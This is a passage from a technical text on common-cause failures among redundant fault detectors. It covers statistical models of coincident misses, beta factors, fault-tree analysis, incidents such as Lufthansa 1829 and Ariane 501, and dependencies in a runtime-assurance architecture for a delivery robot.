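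φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂)/(p₂(1 − p₁)))

For miss rates of 1% and 10%, the maximum φ is 0.30. At that value, the weaker detector misses every fault the stronger one misses, so adding it does not lower the miss rate. With the same φ, two detectors that each miss 1% of faults would together miss less than a third as many as either alone. A published φ is therefore hard to interpret without both miss rates.

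In the delivery robot, the general detector misses 50% of faults and the specialised one misses 1%, so φ within a class can only lie between −0.10 and 0.10. If φ is 0, the robot has 0.18 undetected faults per 10,000 hours. If φ is 0.05, it has 0.27, which halves the benefit of the general detector.

With three detectors, the φ of every pair is not enough to calculate how often all three miss the same fault. If each detector misses 1% of faults and each pair jointly misses 0.307%, all three could miss anything from 0% to 0.307%. To predict this rate for three or more detectors, designers need a model of why the misses coincide.

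### Hard faults and the Eckhardt-Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed a model in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* of how often programs fail on the same input when separate teams write them to the same specification. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the share of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on it. For detectors, x is a fault and θ(x) measures its difficulty as the probability that a randomly chosen team's detector misses it.

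The model starts from a generous assumption about independence. The teams do not influence one another, so for any particular fault, one detector's miss does not change the probability that another detector misses it too. Two detectors both miss fault x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all faults gives

P(both miss) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two detectors failed independently, the probability that both miss a fault would be the square of the average miss probability. For the average pair, it is that square plus the variance in miss probability across faults. Since a variance cannot be negative, the average pair misses the same fault at least as often as independence predicts, and exactly as often only if all faults are equally hard to detect.

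Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But the probability of two tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, more than the 0.25 expected from independent coins. Both coins depend on the same condition, so tails on one makes the 0.6 condition more likely, and with it tails on the other, even though neither coin affects the other.

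The effect is much larger when a few faults are very hard. Suppose detectors miss 1% of faults with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.00101, which makes the average miss rate 1%. The joint miss rate for two detectors is

0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.00101² = 0.0081

The two detectors miss the same fault 0.81% of the time, which is 81 times the rate expected if they were independent. A fault that the first detector misses has a 90% chance of being hard, and the second detector misses 90% of hard faults. The second detector therefore catches only about a fifth of the faults that the first misses.

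Adding more detectors of this kind lowers the joint miss rate slowly. Three would jointly miss 0.73% of faults, and five would miss 0.59%. Voting helps even less. In the previous section, a 2oo3 rule with independent misses reduced a 1% miss rate to 0.03%. With these hard faults, the same rule reduces it only to 0.97%, because at least two of the three detectors usually miss a hard fault and outvote the third even if it reports the fault.

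Eckhardt and Lee calculated a similar effect for programs that vote by majority. In their hypothetical population, every program handled almost 99% of inputs correctly and the average failure probability was 2 in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion, but under their model it took 17. There was hardly any data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they chose the distribution themselves. The example therefore shows how large the error from assuming independence can be, not how large it usually is. A year later, an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written programs failed together more often than independence predicts.

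The model describes an average over all the pairs that teams might build. A particular pair may do better or worse, and two detectors from the same population could even have no misses in common. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that designers can rarely estimate difficulty directly, because they would have to test many separately developed versions on each case. The model is therefore more useful as a reason to doubt the multiplication argument than for calculating a replacement figure.

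### Detectors that find different faults hard

The Eckhardt-Lee model assumes that all teams find the same faults hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption by allowing teams to use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the joint miss rate becomes

P(both miss) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

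Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is negative when the faults that are hard for one method to detect tend to be easy for the other. Both methods then miss the same fault less often than they would if their misses were independent.

Suppose method A misses 90% of the faults in one hard group and method B misses 90% of those in a different hard group. Each group contains 1% of all faults, and each method misses 0.101% of the faults outside its own hard group. Both methods still have an average miss rate of 1%, but the joint miss rate is now

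2 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.00101 + 0.98 × 0.00101² = 0.000019

This is 0.0019%, about a fifth of the independent figure and less than 1/400 of the 0.81% for two detectors that share a hard group.

Using different methods can help even when the covariance is positive. If two detectors built with method A would jointly miss as many faults on average as two built with method B, one of each will jointly miss fewer, as long as the difficulty functions are not identical. When there are more detectors than methods, and the methods are equally good by this measure, spreading the detectors as evenly as possible works best. Five detectors from three methods should be split 2-2-1, not 3-1-1. These results apply when any one detector can trigger the switch. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini warn that mixing methods can make the system worse under a 2oo3 vote.

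They also saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project at the time. Using different sensors reduces the chance that both break at once, but it doesn't prove that two teams will find different faults hard to detect. A camera team and a lidar team might both overlook thin wires across the pavement.

#### Evidence from railway signalling

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the model to data from an experiment with computer science students. The experimenters put eight faults into each of two simulated railway signalling programs. They trained some students to find faults by reading the code and others by testing the program. The analysis used results from 27 code checkers and 36 testers. The researchers estimated how difficult each fault was for each method from the share of students who missed it, then used these estimates to calculate how many faults two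 people would both miss.

| Combination | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each, assuming independence | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One of each, from the estimated difficulties | 19.9% | 17.9% |

A pair of one checker and one tester had the lowest joint miss rate in both programs, although testers missed more faults than checkers on average. In program 2, the pair did better than independence predicts because many of the faults that were hard to find by testing were easy to find by reading the code. In program 1, the covariance was slightly positive, so the pair did slightly worse than independence predicts.

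With only 16 faults, the sign of the covariance could easily differ in another program. In addition, the students were searching for design errors, whereas a detector must notice a fault in a running machine within a fraction of a second. The data support using different methods but don't justify assuming a particular φ between two detectors.

### Dependence within and across fault classes

A correlation over all faults mixes two kinds of dependence. Detectors may specialise in different fault classes, and they may tend to miss the same faults within a class. The delivery robot's coverage matrix shows how misleading the overall correlation can be.

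The robot has 36 faults per 10,000 hours. Its timing detector misses 1% of the 20 late outputs and all 16 of the other faults, so its overall miss rate is 16.2/36 = 45%. The same calculation gives the other overall rates.

| Detector | Miss rate in its own class | Miss rate over all faults |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 1% | 45.0% |
| Scene | 1% | 72.5% |
| Position | 1% | 86.3% |
| Intrusion | 1% | 97.3% |

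Multiplying the four detectors' overall miss rates gives an estimate that all four miss the same fault 27% of the time. The true figure is 0.36/36 = 1%. The estimate is too high because the misses are negatively dependent. When the timing detector misses a fault, the fault is probably in a class that another detector covers. For example, φ between the timing and scene detectors' misses is −0.68.

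If the four detectors kept their overall miss rates but became statistically independent, the robot would miss 27 times as many faults. Designers therefore want strong negative dependence across fault classes, rather than zero correlation, so that each detector catches what the others miss.

The overall correlation within a class can hide a problem. Suppose a camera detector and an infrared detector both look for commands that would drive the robot into a person. A test with 1,000 such commands by day and 1,000 at night gives the following results.

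| Time | Camera misses | Infrared misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 100 | 500 | 90 |
| Night | 500 | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 600 | 600 | 180 |

Each detector misses 30% of the commands overall, and they both miss the same 9%. Since 30% × 30% = 9%, φ is zero and the detectors appear independent, although their misses are correlated both by day and at night. By day, the infrared detector misses 90 of the 100 commands that the camera misses, and at night the camera misses 90 of the 100 that the infrared detector misses. If the misses were independent within each period, both detectors would miss only 50 commands by day and 50 at night, or 5% overall.

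Littlewood, Popov and Strigini separate the two effects with the formula

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + covariance between classes + average covariance within classes

In this example, the covariance due to differences between day and night is −0.04 and the average covariance within each period is +0.04, so the total is zero. A designer who looked only at the total would not know that something makes both detectors miss the same people. In the robot's original matrix, the covariance within each class is zero.

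The overall miss rates and correlations also depend on the mix of faults. They change if the robot moves to a district with more late outputs and fewer unfamiliar scenes, even if every detector works as before. Designers can recalculate the overall figures from the miss rates and joint miss rates for each fault class, provided that conditions within the classes stay the same.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini expect that cases within one class will usually pose similar problems for different teams, which would make the covariance within classes positive. They therefore suggest treating the sum that assumes independence within each class as the lowest rate a developer may claim. For the robot with its general detector, this rate is 0.18 undetected faults per 10,000 hours. Its designers would need evidence of negative dependence within the classes to claim a lower one.

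Class averages are good enough for predicting the joint miss rate when the covariance within each class is close to zero, as it happened to be in the railway data. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues divided the 16 faults into two classes by whether the code involved labels for sections of a train's route. Checkers missed 70% of the faults with route labels and 33% of the others, while testers missed 29% and 55%. These averages alone gave a predicted joint miss rate of 18.8% for one checker and one tester, almost the same as the 18.9% from the data on individual faults.

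The class averages were less accurate for two checkers using the same method. Calculating from those averages gave an estimate that both checkers would miss 20.7% of the faults, but the data on individual faults gave 24.4%. Some faults within a class were much harder to find than others, and two checkers tended to miss the same ones. Similarly, a coverage matrix can give a reasonable estimate for two different detectors but underestimate how often two copies of one detector will miss the same fault.

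This error can change a design decision. For a hypothetical program with equal numbers of both fault classes, the class averages predict that two testers would miss 19.2% of faults and a mixed pair 19.4%, which slightly favours two testers. But if faults within each class vary in difficulty as they did in the experiment, two testers would miss about 23%, while the figure for the mixed pair barely changes, so the mixed pair is the better choice.

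### The beta-factor model

Engineers who install several copies of the same equipment often use a simpler model. They assume that a fixed share of each copy's failures, called the beta factor (β), comes from causes that disable all the copies at once. The remaining failures are independent. If each of n copies fails with a small probability p, the probability that all of them fail is approximately

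P(all fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Adding copies shrinks the second term but leaves βp unchanged. This is the floor, and further copies cannot lower it.

Suppose the delivery robot uses several copies of its timing detector. Each copy misses 1% of late outputs, and 10% of those misses come from a common cause, such as a failure of the clock that all the copies use. The common cause therefore makes every copy miss the same 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of late outputs. If the other misses are independent, two copies both miss about 0.1% + (0.9%)² = 0.108% of late outputs. A third copy reduces this to about 0.1001%, and no number of copies can bring it below 0.1%.

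Over 10,000 hours, the expected number of undetected late outputs is 0.0216 with two copies and 0.0200 with three. With two copies, it would be 0.002 if they failed independently. To get below 0.0200, the designers have to remove common causes. If they gave each copy its own clock and reduced β to 2%, two copies would miss 0.03% of late outputs, which is less than any number of copies could with a β of 10%.

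For two identical detectors with a low miss rate p, β is nearly equal to φ. For example, when β is 0.10 and p is 0.01, φ is 0.099.

#### Estimating beta with a checklist

Common cause failures are rare, so a single project seldom has enough of them to calculate β from its own records. Annex D of IEC 61508-6 (2010), part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, provides a scoring method for hardware. Engineers use a list of questions to award points for the defences in place against common causes, then convert the score into β using tables. More defences lead to a lower β. They then apply β to the failure rate of one channel (one complete set of the duplicated equipment) to calculate how much common causes add to the system's probability of failure.

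BETAPLUS, a different scoring model, includes examples of such questions. In its checklist in *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, one of two score columns gives up to 85 points for programmable channels on separate circuit boards, 90 for separate racks, and 95 for separate rooms or buildings. For diversity, the same column gives up to 100 points for combining an electronic channel with a mechanical or pneumatic one, but only 70 for combining a computer with hard-wired electronics. The assessor can award any part of the maximum. Engineers cannot use these points with the IEC tables.

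A checklist makes designers consider defences they might otherwise forget, and it lets them compare two layouts before building either. But the score measures the presence of defences, not the number of joint failures, and two assessors may score the same equipment differently. A β from a checklist is therefore an informed estimate that designers should replace with measurements when they can.

#### Where the beta factor misleads

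The model assumes that a common cause disables every copy. Overheating might disable two of three detectors but not the one nearest the fan. The model would then overestimate how often all three fail. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, covers alternatives such as the multiple beta-factor model, which allows for common causes that affect only some copies.

The model also ties the common cause rate to the miss rate of a single detector, so a value of β goes out of date when a detector's independent misses fall but its common cause misses do not. Suppose the designers improve the timing detector's program so that its independent misses fall from 0.9% to 0.09%, while the shared clock still causes misses at a rate of 0.1%. The total miss rate is now 0.19%. If they keep β at 10%, they will calculate a floor of 0.019%, but the true floor is still 0.1%. The correct β is now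 53%, because the clock causes more than half of the remaining misses.

The formula uses one miss rate for all detectors, which is another problem when the detectors are diverse. If one detector misses 1% of faults and another misses 10%, a β of 10% gives common misses of 0.1% when applied to the better detector and 1% when applied to the weaker one. Adding the weaker detector to the better one therefore either cuts the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% or doesn't reduce it at all, depending on which rate is used. The model also cannot represent negative dependence, because β cannot be less than zero. Designers can use φ or joint miss rates for each fault class instead.

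Extrapolating from two detectors to more can overestimate or underestimate how often they all miss the same fault. The table below compares three assumptions for detectors that each miss 1% of faults.

| Number of detectors | Independent misses | 10% of misses from common causes | 1% of faults missed with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% | 0.81% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% | 0.73% |
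| 5 | 0.00000001% | 0.1% | 0.59% |

In the last column, the joint miss rate keeps falling slowly as detectors are added, because each new detector has a 10% chance of reporting a hard fault. If engineers chose β to match that column's 0.81% for two detectors, they would wrongly conclude that more detectors bring almost no benefit. Engineers cannot tell from data on pairs whether the joint misses come from a common cause that disables every detector or from faults that are hard to detect.

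The IEC method also covers only hardware-related common causes, but detectors can miss the same fault even when all their hardware is working. In the fog example from the first section, a hardware checklist might give the camera and lidar detectors a β of 2%. With a miss rate of 1% for each detector, this predicts a joint miss rate of 0.03%. The actual joint rate is 1% because fog causes both detectors to miss the same faults without damaging either.

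## Finding causes that could disable several detectors at once

A beta factor or a value of φ estimates how often detectors fail together, but designers need to know what causes these joint failures to prevent them. Engineers usually look for the causes with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from one unwanted event and branches into the combinations of faults that could produce it.

### Drawing the fault tree

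A fault tree has two main kinds of gate. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient on their own, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. For the delivery robot, take the event that the robot drives on after its neural network has misread an unfamiliar scene. It happens if the network misreads the scene (M), the scene detector misses this (S) and the general detector misses it too (G). The hypothetical figures from the coverage matrix give

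10 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05 undetected faults per 10,000 hours

This multiplication assumes that the three inputs of the AND gate are independent, so the analyst asks what single event could make all of them true.

Suppose the general detector estimates distances with the same camera that supplies the network and the scene detector. A defect in the camera's software makes it repeat its last image, which shows an empty pavement. The network drives on, the scene detector receives a familiar image, and the general detector finds no obstacle. The timing detector doesn't help, because the network's outputs still arrive on time. If D is the frozen image, it belongs under every input of the gate:

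(M or D) and (S or D) and (G or D) = (M and S and G) or D

A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the top event, and from which no event can be left out. The original tree had a minimal cut set of three events. The new tree adds one that contains only D. If the image freezes at a dangerous moment 0.2 times per 10,000 hours, the total rises from 0.05 to 0.25.

The complete procedure has five steps.

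1. Draw a tree for each hazard, down to the sensors, power supplies and programs that each detector needs.
2. Mark every AND gate and write down why its inputs should be independent.
3. Go through a list of things the inputs might share, and ask whether any of them could make all the inputs true.
4. Add each cause to every branch it affects, and recalculate.
5. For each cause, decide whether to remove the shared part, detect its failure, make its failure lead to a safe state, or verify that it is reliable enough.

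Too little detail in step 1 can hide a shared cause. For example, if the analyst stops at "scene detector misses" and "general detector misses", the camera never appears in the tree and nobody asks about it.

The following list covers the things that detectors most often share.

| Shared item | How it could defeat several of the robot's detectors |
|---|---|
| Sensors | One frozen camera image misleads every detector that uses the camera |
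| Power | A blown fuse turns off two detectors |
| Clock | The clock runs slow, so late outputs and late heartbeats both appear punctual |
| Processor and memory | One program fills the memory and the others stop |
| Software | Two detectors use the same library, which converts distances wrongly |
| Training data | Wrongly labelled snow scenes teach the network errors and make snow familiar to the scene detector |
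| Requirements | The specification omits steep pavements, so no team tests on them |
| Developers | One engineer misreads a sensor manual and writes two detectors accordingly |
| Maintenance | A technician refits two sensors with the wrong bracket |
| Environment | Fog, heat or radio interference affects several sensors |
| Attackers | One stolen password gives access to every detector's settings |

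An analyst can find a shared fuse on a wiring diagram, but has to ask the people who did the work to uncover a shared misunderstanding of a manual, because drawings don't show it.

Some shared failures are easy to make harmless. If the robot's brakes need power to stay released, a power cut stops the robot. If each detector sends a regular signal while it is healthy and the switching logic treats a missing signal as a trigger, a blown fuse that disables two detectors causes a false trip instead of letting a fault go undetected. This remedy works only if the machine can reach a safe state without the lost part, as a robot can by parking but a rocket in flight cannot.

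### Methods in aviation, road vehicles and nuclear power

ARP4761A (2023), a guideline from the standards body SAE International, describes the three analyses that civil aviation uses to search for common causes of failure. In zonal safety analysis, engineers examine the aircraft one compartment at a time to determine what a leak, a loose part or an overheated wire could do to nearby equipment. In particular risks analysis, they take one outside event at a time, such as a fire, a bird strike or a burst tyre, and trace everything it could damage. In common mode analysis, they return to the AND gates of the fault tree and check whether an error in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance could defeat the assumed independence.

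The loss of hydraulic power on United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989 shows why the location of components needs its own analysis. A fan disk in the DC-10's tail engine broke apart. Fragments cut the lines of two of the three separate hydraulic systems, and forces from the engine failure fractured the third. A diagram of the systems' functions would show three independent supplies, but their lines ran close together. A zonal analysis would examine how close the lines were, and a particular risks analysis would trace the path of the fragments. For the delivery robot, the same two analyses might find that all the detector cables run under one leaky lid, and that a fall from a kerb could loosen several connectors at once.

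The road vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers this search in part 9 of its 2018 edition, under the name dependent failure analysis. It separates common cause failures from cascading failures, in which one component's failure causes another's. Two detectors that stop because their shared processor overheats have failed from a common cause. A failure cascades when one detector hangs and uses all the processor time, so that the other can't run. The standard defines freedom from interference as the absence of cascading failures between components, and independence as the absence of both kinds of failure. Isolating programs from one another helps prevent cascading failures but doesn't protect against an overheating processor. Carmakers need evidence of independence if they want to divide a safety requirement between redundant components and develop each to a lower level of rigour.

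NUREG/CR-7007 (2010), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, classifies the ways two systems can differ into seven attributes of diversity. The right-hand column applies them to two obstacle detectors.

| Attribute | How two obstacle detectors could differ |
|---|---|
| Design | One uses a programmable computer and the other a fixed electronic circuit |
| Equipment manufacturer | Different companies make the equipment |
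| Logic processing equipment | The processors have different architectures |
| Function | One predicts a collision and the other limits speed near obstacles |
| Life cycle | Different teams design, program, test and install them |
| Logic | They use different algorithms |
| Signal | One measures reflected light and the other contact with a bumper |

The report combines these attributes into three basic strategies. The most thorough uses different technologies, such as analogue and digital electronics. The second uses different approaches within one technology, such as an ordinary processor and a programmable logic chip. The third uses different architectures within one approach, such as two makes of processor.

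These classifications help designers find similarities they might have overlooked, but designers can't use them to establish that the remaining similarities are harmless. Two detectors could differ in six of the seven attributes and still both fail in the same fog because they depend on light. For a particular cause in the fault tree, the most important attribute is the one that prevents that cause from disabling both detectors.

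### Three failures of redundant units

Official investigations of two Airbus flights and a rocket launch found this kind of coupling between redundant units. In one case the units were exposed to the same freezing conditions, in another they underwent the same maintenance task, and in the third they ran the same program.

#### Lufthansa Flight 1829

On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board went into a dive while climbing out of Bilbao. The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large, so the flight control computers lower the nose when the measured angle passes a threshold. This protection caused the dive, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

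About eight minutes after take-off, at an outside temperature of −35°C, sensors 1 and 2 froze. The angle the system calculated from them stayed at about 4.5°. This caused no trouble at first because the threshold was higher, but the threshold falls as the aircraft flies faster, and by Mach 0.675 it was down to 4.2°. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection became active at once and lowered the nose. He pulled the sidestick as far back as three quarters of its travel, but the rate of descent reached 4,000 feet per minute. The captain then took over and pulled it fully back, and the aircraft levelled off about 4,000 feet below its earlier height.

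The computers had a detector for faulty sensors. It compared each reading with the average of all three and rejected the unit behind any reading that was too far away. Let both frozen sensors read F and the healthy one H. The average is (2F + H)/3, so

distance of the healthy reading from the average = ⅔ × |F − H|

distance of each frozen reading from the average = ⅓ × |F − H|

The healthy reading reaches the limit first, whatever the limit is. The computers rejected sensor 3 about a minute after the protection had activated. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* confirms that this sensor was not frozen.

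The computers use only units 1 and 2 as long as both pass the comparison, so the rejection of unit 3 did not start the dive. But it misdirected the search for the fault. The aircraft's fault display listed sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested turning off its unit if necessary. The crew did so, and nothing changed. After comparing the three values, the technicians concluded that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. Nearly an hour after the dive, the crew turned off unit 2. With unit 3 already rejected, this left the computers with too few units to keep the protection running, and the crew no longer had to hold the sidestick back. The aircraft landed safely with no injuries.

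Checking each sensor against its own history might have caught the fault earlier, because the two readings stayed constant while the aircraft climbed, turned and accelerated. The delivery robot's position detector uses the same kind of evidence. The BFU found no damage or contamination in the sensors that would explain the blockage.

The remedies after this and similar events cover the sensors, their mounting plates and the flight control computers. US Department of Transportation records describe a rule that requires operators to replace certain sensors and test the heating of others, and an earlier requirement to replace conic mounting plates with flat ones. Another entry describes a rule that requires new software in the flight control computers or upgraded units. In an earlier case, an A330 with conic plates had all its angle-of-attack sensors blocked during a climb, according to a directive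 from Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2012). Comparing the sensors' readings doesn't reveal the fault when they all freeze at a similar angle.

#### The Perpignan accident

On 27 November 2008, a crew flew a repainted XL Airways A320 on a check flight near Perpignan. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft with water without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. The BEA, the French investigation bureau, found that water got into the sensor bodies and later froze (reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives). Soon after the aircraft reached about 32,000 feet, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving (Flight Safety Foundation). They stayed at almost the same angle, 4.2° and 3.8°, until the end of the flight (investigation, quoted by Code7700).

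The crew later slowed the aircraft to test its low-speed protection. As an aircraft slows in level flight, its angle of attack must increase to maintain lift. The frozen sensors kept reporting about 4°, so the protection did not activate. The crew kept slowing until the aircraft stalled. According to *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, they then failed to take the action needed to recover and lost control. The BEA also lists fatigue and poor coordination among the three pilots in the cockpit as probable contributing factors.

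In this accident, the aircraft slowed down after its sensors froze, so the true angle rose above the frozen reading, which led to a miss. The Lufthansa aircraft accelerated instead, so the threshold fell below the frozen reading and led to a false trip. An analyst who finds a shared cause therefore has to check both whether it could suppress a correct trigger and whether it could produce a wrong one.

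An analyst would find the coupling at Perpignan only by going through the maintenance tasks and asking which of them affect more than one redundant unit, because the water hose was not part of the aircraft and would not appear in drawings of its systems. Protective covers remove this particular cause. The delivery robot's operators could also clean or adjust redundant sensors on different days and check one before working on the next.

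#### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's movements and orientation, with one active and the other ready to take over. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) found that the units had identical hardware and software and stopped for the same reason. The back-up unit failed first and the active one failed within 72 milliseconds, so the main computer had nothing to switch to.

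The programs in both units tried to convert a large number into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number came from the alignment function and depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The function had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because the earlier Ariane 4 had needed this in case of a late hold in the countdown. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded the limit.

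Engineers had identified seven variables that carried this risk. They protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' requirements, and no test ran the units on that trajectory. In the full flight simulations, specially written software replaced the units.

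When the conversion failed, each unit detected the error, reported a failure and shut down, as its specification required. The active unit also sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data, and the engine nozzles swung to their limits. The shutdown rule makes sense for a random hardware failure, because a second unit will almost certainly still be working. But a software error shuts down two healthy units, because both run the same program on the same trajectory and make the same error.

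A second team writing its own software might have protected the conversion and avoided the crash, but it would have received the same requirements, which omitted the trajectory and included the shutdown rule. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* addresses these shared requirements by calling for engineers to stop functions that a flight no longer needs, test with realistic data and as much real equipment as possible, and keep sensors sending their best available data. A poor estimate can mislead a controller that treats it as a good one, so the sensor should mark such data as doubtful. In its *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report*, ESA committed to re-examining the software in all the rocket's equipment and making its tests more representative.

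### When shared measurements are false

Comparing sensors works as long as most of them are right. At least under simple assumptions, we can determine precisely how many false readings a detector can tolerate.

Suppose n sensors measure the same quantity without noise and up to q of them may report any value. With four sensors and q = 2, two might read 1 m and two might read 5 m, and no calculation could tell which pair is false. With five sensors, at least three are correct and agree, so they outnumber the false ones. In general, the designer needs n ≥ 2q + 1. Three sensors are therefore enough to handle one arbitrary fault, but not two frozen sensors.

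Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, extends this condition to switching monitors whose sensors measure different things. The monitor can keep the machine safe against false data on any q channels only if the channels that remain after removing any 2q still determine the machine's state. Al-Eryani also proves that this condition is sufficient for linear systems without measurement noise, where the monitor switches only once the state has left a set region. The monitor doesn't always need the whole state, because it only has to tell which side of the safety boundary the machine is on. In a model of a six-cell mobile network, the monitor tolerated one false channel when every cell counted towards safety, two when only one cell did, and three when only the total load did.

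Trusted channels change the result much more. If the sensors that an attacker can't influence are enough to determine the state, the system can tolerate every other channel being false at once. In the network model, adding a third trusted counter raised the number of tolerable false channels from two to six. Unexpectedly, the model tolerated two false channels when two trusted counters were in neighbouring cells, but only one when they were far apart. Al-Eryani warns that another layout could reverse this, so designers have to calculate the effect of each placement.

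When the readings fit both a safe and a dangerous state, the monitor can still switch if any state consistent with the data is dangerous. In the noise-free simulations, this rule kept the system within its limits, while a monitor that assumed the wrong state lost control of it. However, the rule lets an attacker who can drive the system close to the boundary force a switch at will. These results come from one author's preprint and a simplified model, but the two-against-two example shows that the underlying limit doesn't depend on the details.

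The cautious rule suits a delivery robot, which can brake if one sensor reports an obstacle at 0.4 m and another at 3 m. It suits the Lufthansa flight less well, because lowering the nose would prevent a stall if the high angle was correct but cause a dive if the low angle was correct, so no fixed response was right in both cases. More copies of the same sensor would have helped only if they had not frozen too. A different kind of evidence would have been better, and the crew had some, because they checked the airspeed against tables of pitch and engine power.

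Authenticating the sensors' messages can prove that a reading came from the right sensor, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a frozen sensor also sends properly signed readings.

### Dependencies in the architecture of Biondi and colleagues

A fault tree shows what the triggers in the architecture of Biondi and colleagues have in common, although they cover different fault classes and use different techniques. The top event is harm from a fault because the safe controller doesn't take over in time. An AND gate joins the detectors' failures to detect the fault, and an OR gate above it adds failures of the hypervisor, the switching logic and the safe controller. If any of those three components fails, the number of detectors that reported the fault makes no difference.

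| Dependency | What its failure affects | What designers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Isolation, messages between domains, and the security and health monitors | Verify it, and add a separate device that can stop the machine |
| Switching logic | Every trigger | Verify it and test it regularly |
| Safe controller | Every recovery | Verify it for each fault that can trigger it |
| One computer, with its clock and power supply | All detectors and both controllers | Add a second computer, or make power loss lead to a safe state |
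| Simple sensors that both domains read | Functional monitor, safe controller and possibly the primary controller | Reserve a sensor for the critical domain |
| Watchdog deadline from the inference engine | Detection of late outputs | Add a limit that doesn't depend on the engine |
| Look-ahead simulator in the non-critical domain | Early warning | Move it to an isolated domain |
| Copy of the primary controller in the simulator | Detection of the controller's own misjudgements | Use other detectors for these |

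#### Parts that designers must verify

The architecture needs both the switching logic and the safe controller, but designers can keep them small enough to verify. Biondi and colleagues require the safe controller to keep the machine safe for any input the sensors produce. Taken literally, this includes false readings, which makes the requirement very demanding. The delivery robot may be able to meet it because it can apply full brakes without knowing its position, but an inverted pendulum can't balance without correct angles.

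Verification before delivery doesn't cover parts that break later. A dead switching logic has no visible effect while the primary controller works well, so it can remain undetected for weeks. Suppose a hardware defect disables the delivery robot's switch once per 10,000 hours on average, and the operators test the switch every T hours. The defect then lasts T/2 hours on average before a test reveals it. With a test every 200 hours, the switch is dead for 100 of the 10,000 hours, or 1% of the time. During that time, all the robot's faults go unanswered:

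36 × 0.01 = 0.36 faults per 10,000 hours

This is as many as all four detectors miss in normal operation. A test every ten hours, at the start of each working day, reduces the figure to 0.018.

The hypervisor is harder to verify because it does more. If a defect stops it, the security and health monitors stop too, just when the health monitor would have had the most to report. Designers can partly remove this dependency by adding a small separate circuit with its own clock. The critical domain sends the circuit a regular pulse, and if the pulse stops, the circuit cuts power to the motors and the brakes close. This protects against a crash, but not against a hypervisor that keeps running but corrupts the messages it carries. It also works only for machines that can stop safely.

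The security monitor also depends on the domain it checks. In Biondi and colleagues' example, it reports forbidden jumps if the non-critical domain enforces control-flow integrity. Designers therefore have to verify that an intruder in that domain can't turn off the enforcement before the first report.

#### Parts that designers can separate

Because both domains read the simple sensors, one wrong distance reading could cause errors in the functional monitor, the safe controller and any network that uses it. A sensor that only the critical domain can read removes part of this dependency if it works on a different principle or is at least in a different place. While the sensors are shared, the designers can still verify that the non-critical domain can only read them. If that domain could also change a sensor's settings, an intruder there could deprive the functional monitor of correct readings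 without accessing the critical domain.

The watchdog's dependency is less obvious. Its deadline comes from the timing guarantees of the inference engine, the software that runs the neural networks, which is in the domain that the design does not trust. The watchdog trips falsely if the guarantee is too optimistic and responds late if it is too pessimistic. Basing the deadline on a physical limit avoids this dependency. Suppose the delivery robot moves at 1 m/s with a clear path of 2 m, needs 0.25 m to brake and covers 0.05 m while it switches. That leaves 1.7 m, so it can safely continue for 1.7 seconds without a new command, regardless of the engine's timing guarantees. The engine's much shorter deadline can remain as an early warning.

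The look-ahead simulator shares its domain, graphics processors and software with the primary controller. If that domain crashes, both stop, although the watchdog can still detect the missing outputs. An intruder is more dangerous than a crash because they could make the simulator report that all is well. The switching logic should therefore accept a warning from the simulator but never treat the absence of one as evidence of safety. Moving the simulator to its own domain or computer would remove this dependency but require more hardware.

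Because the simulator contains a copy of the primary controller, the two aren't independent even if they run in separate domains. The copy makes the same perceptual errors as the network, as with the overturned truck, and the simulator can reveal them only if its images reproduce the object accurately. Simulating only the safe controller avoids the copy but gives less warning. To find the network's perceptual errors, designers need detectors that don't rely on the network.

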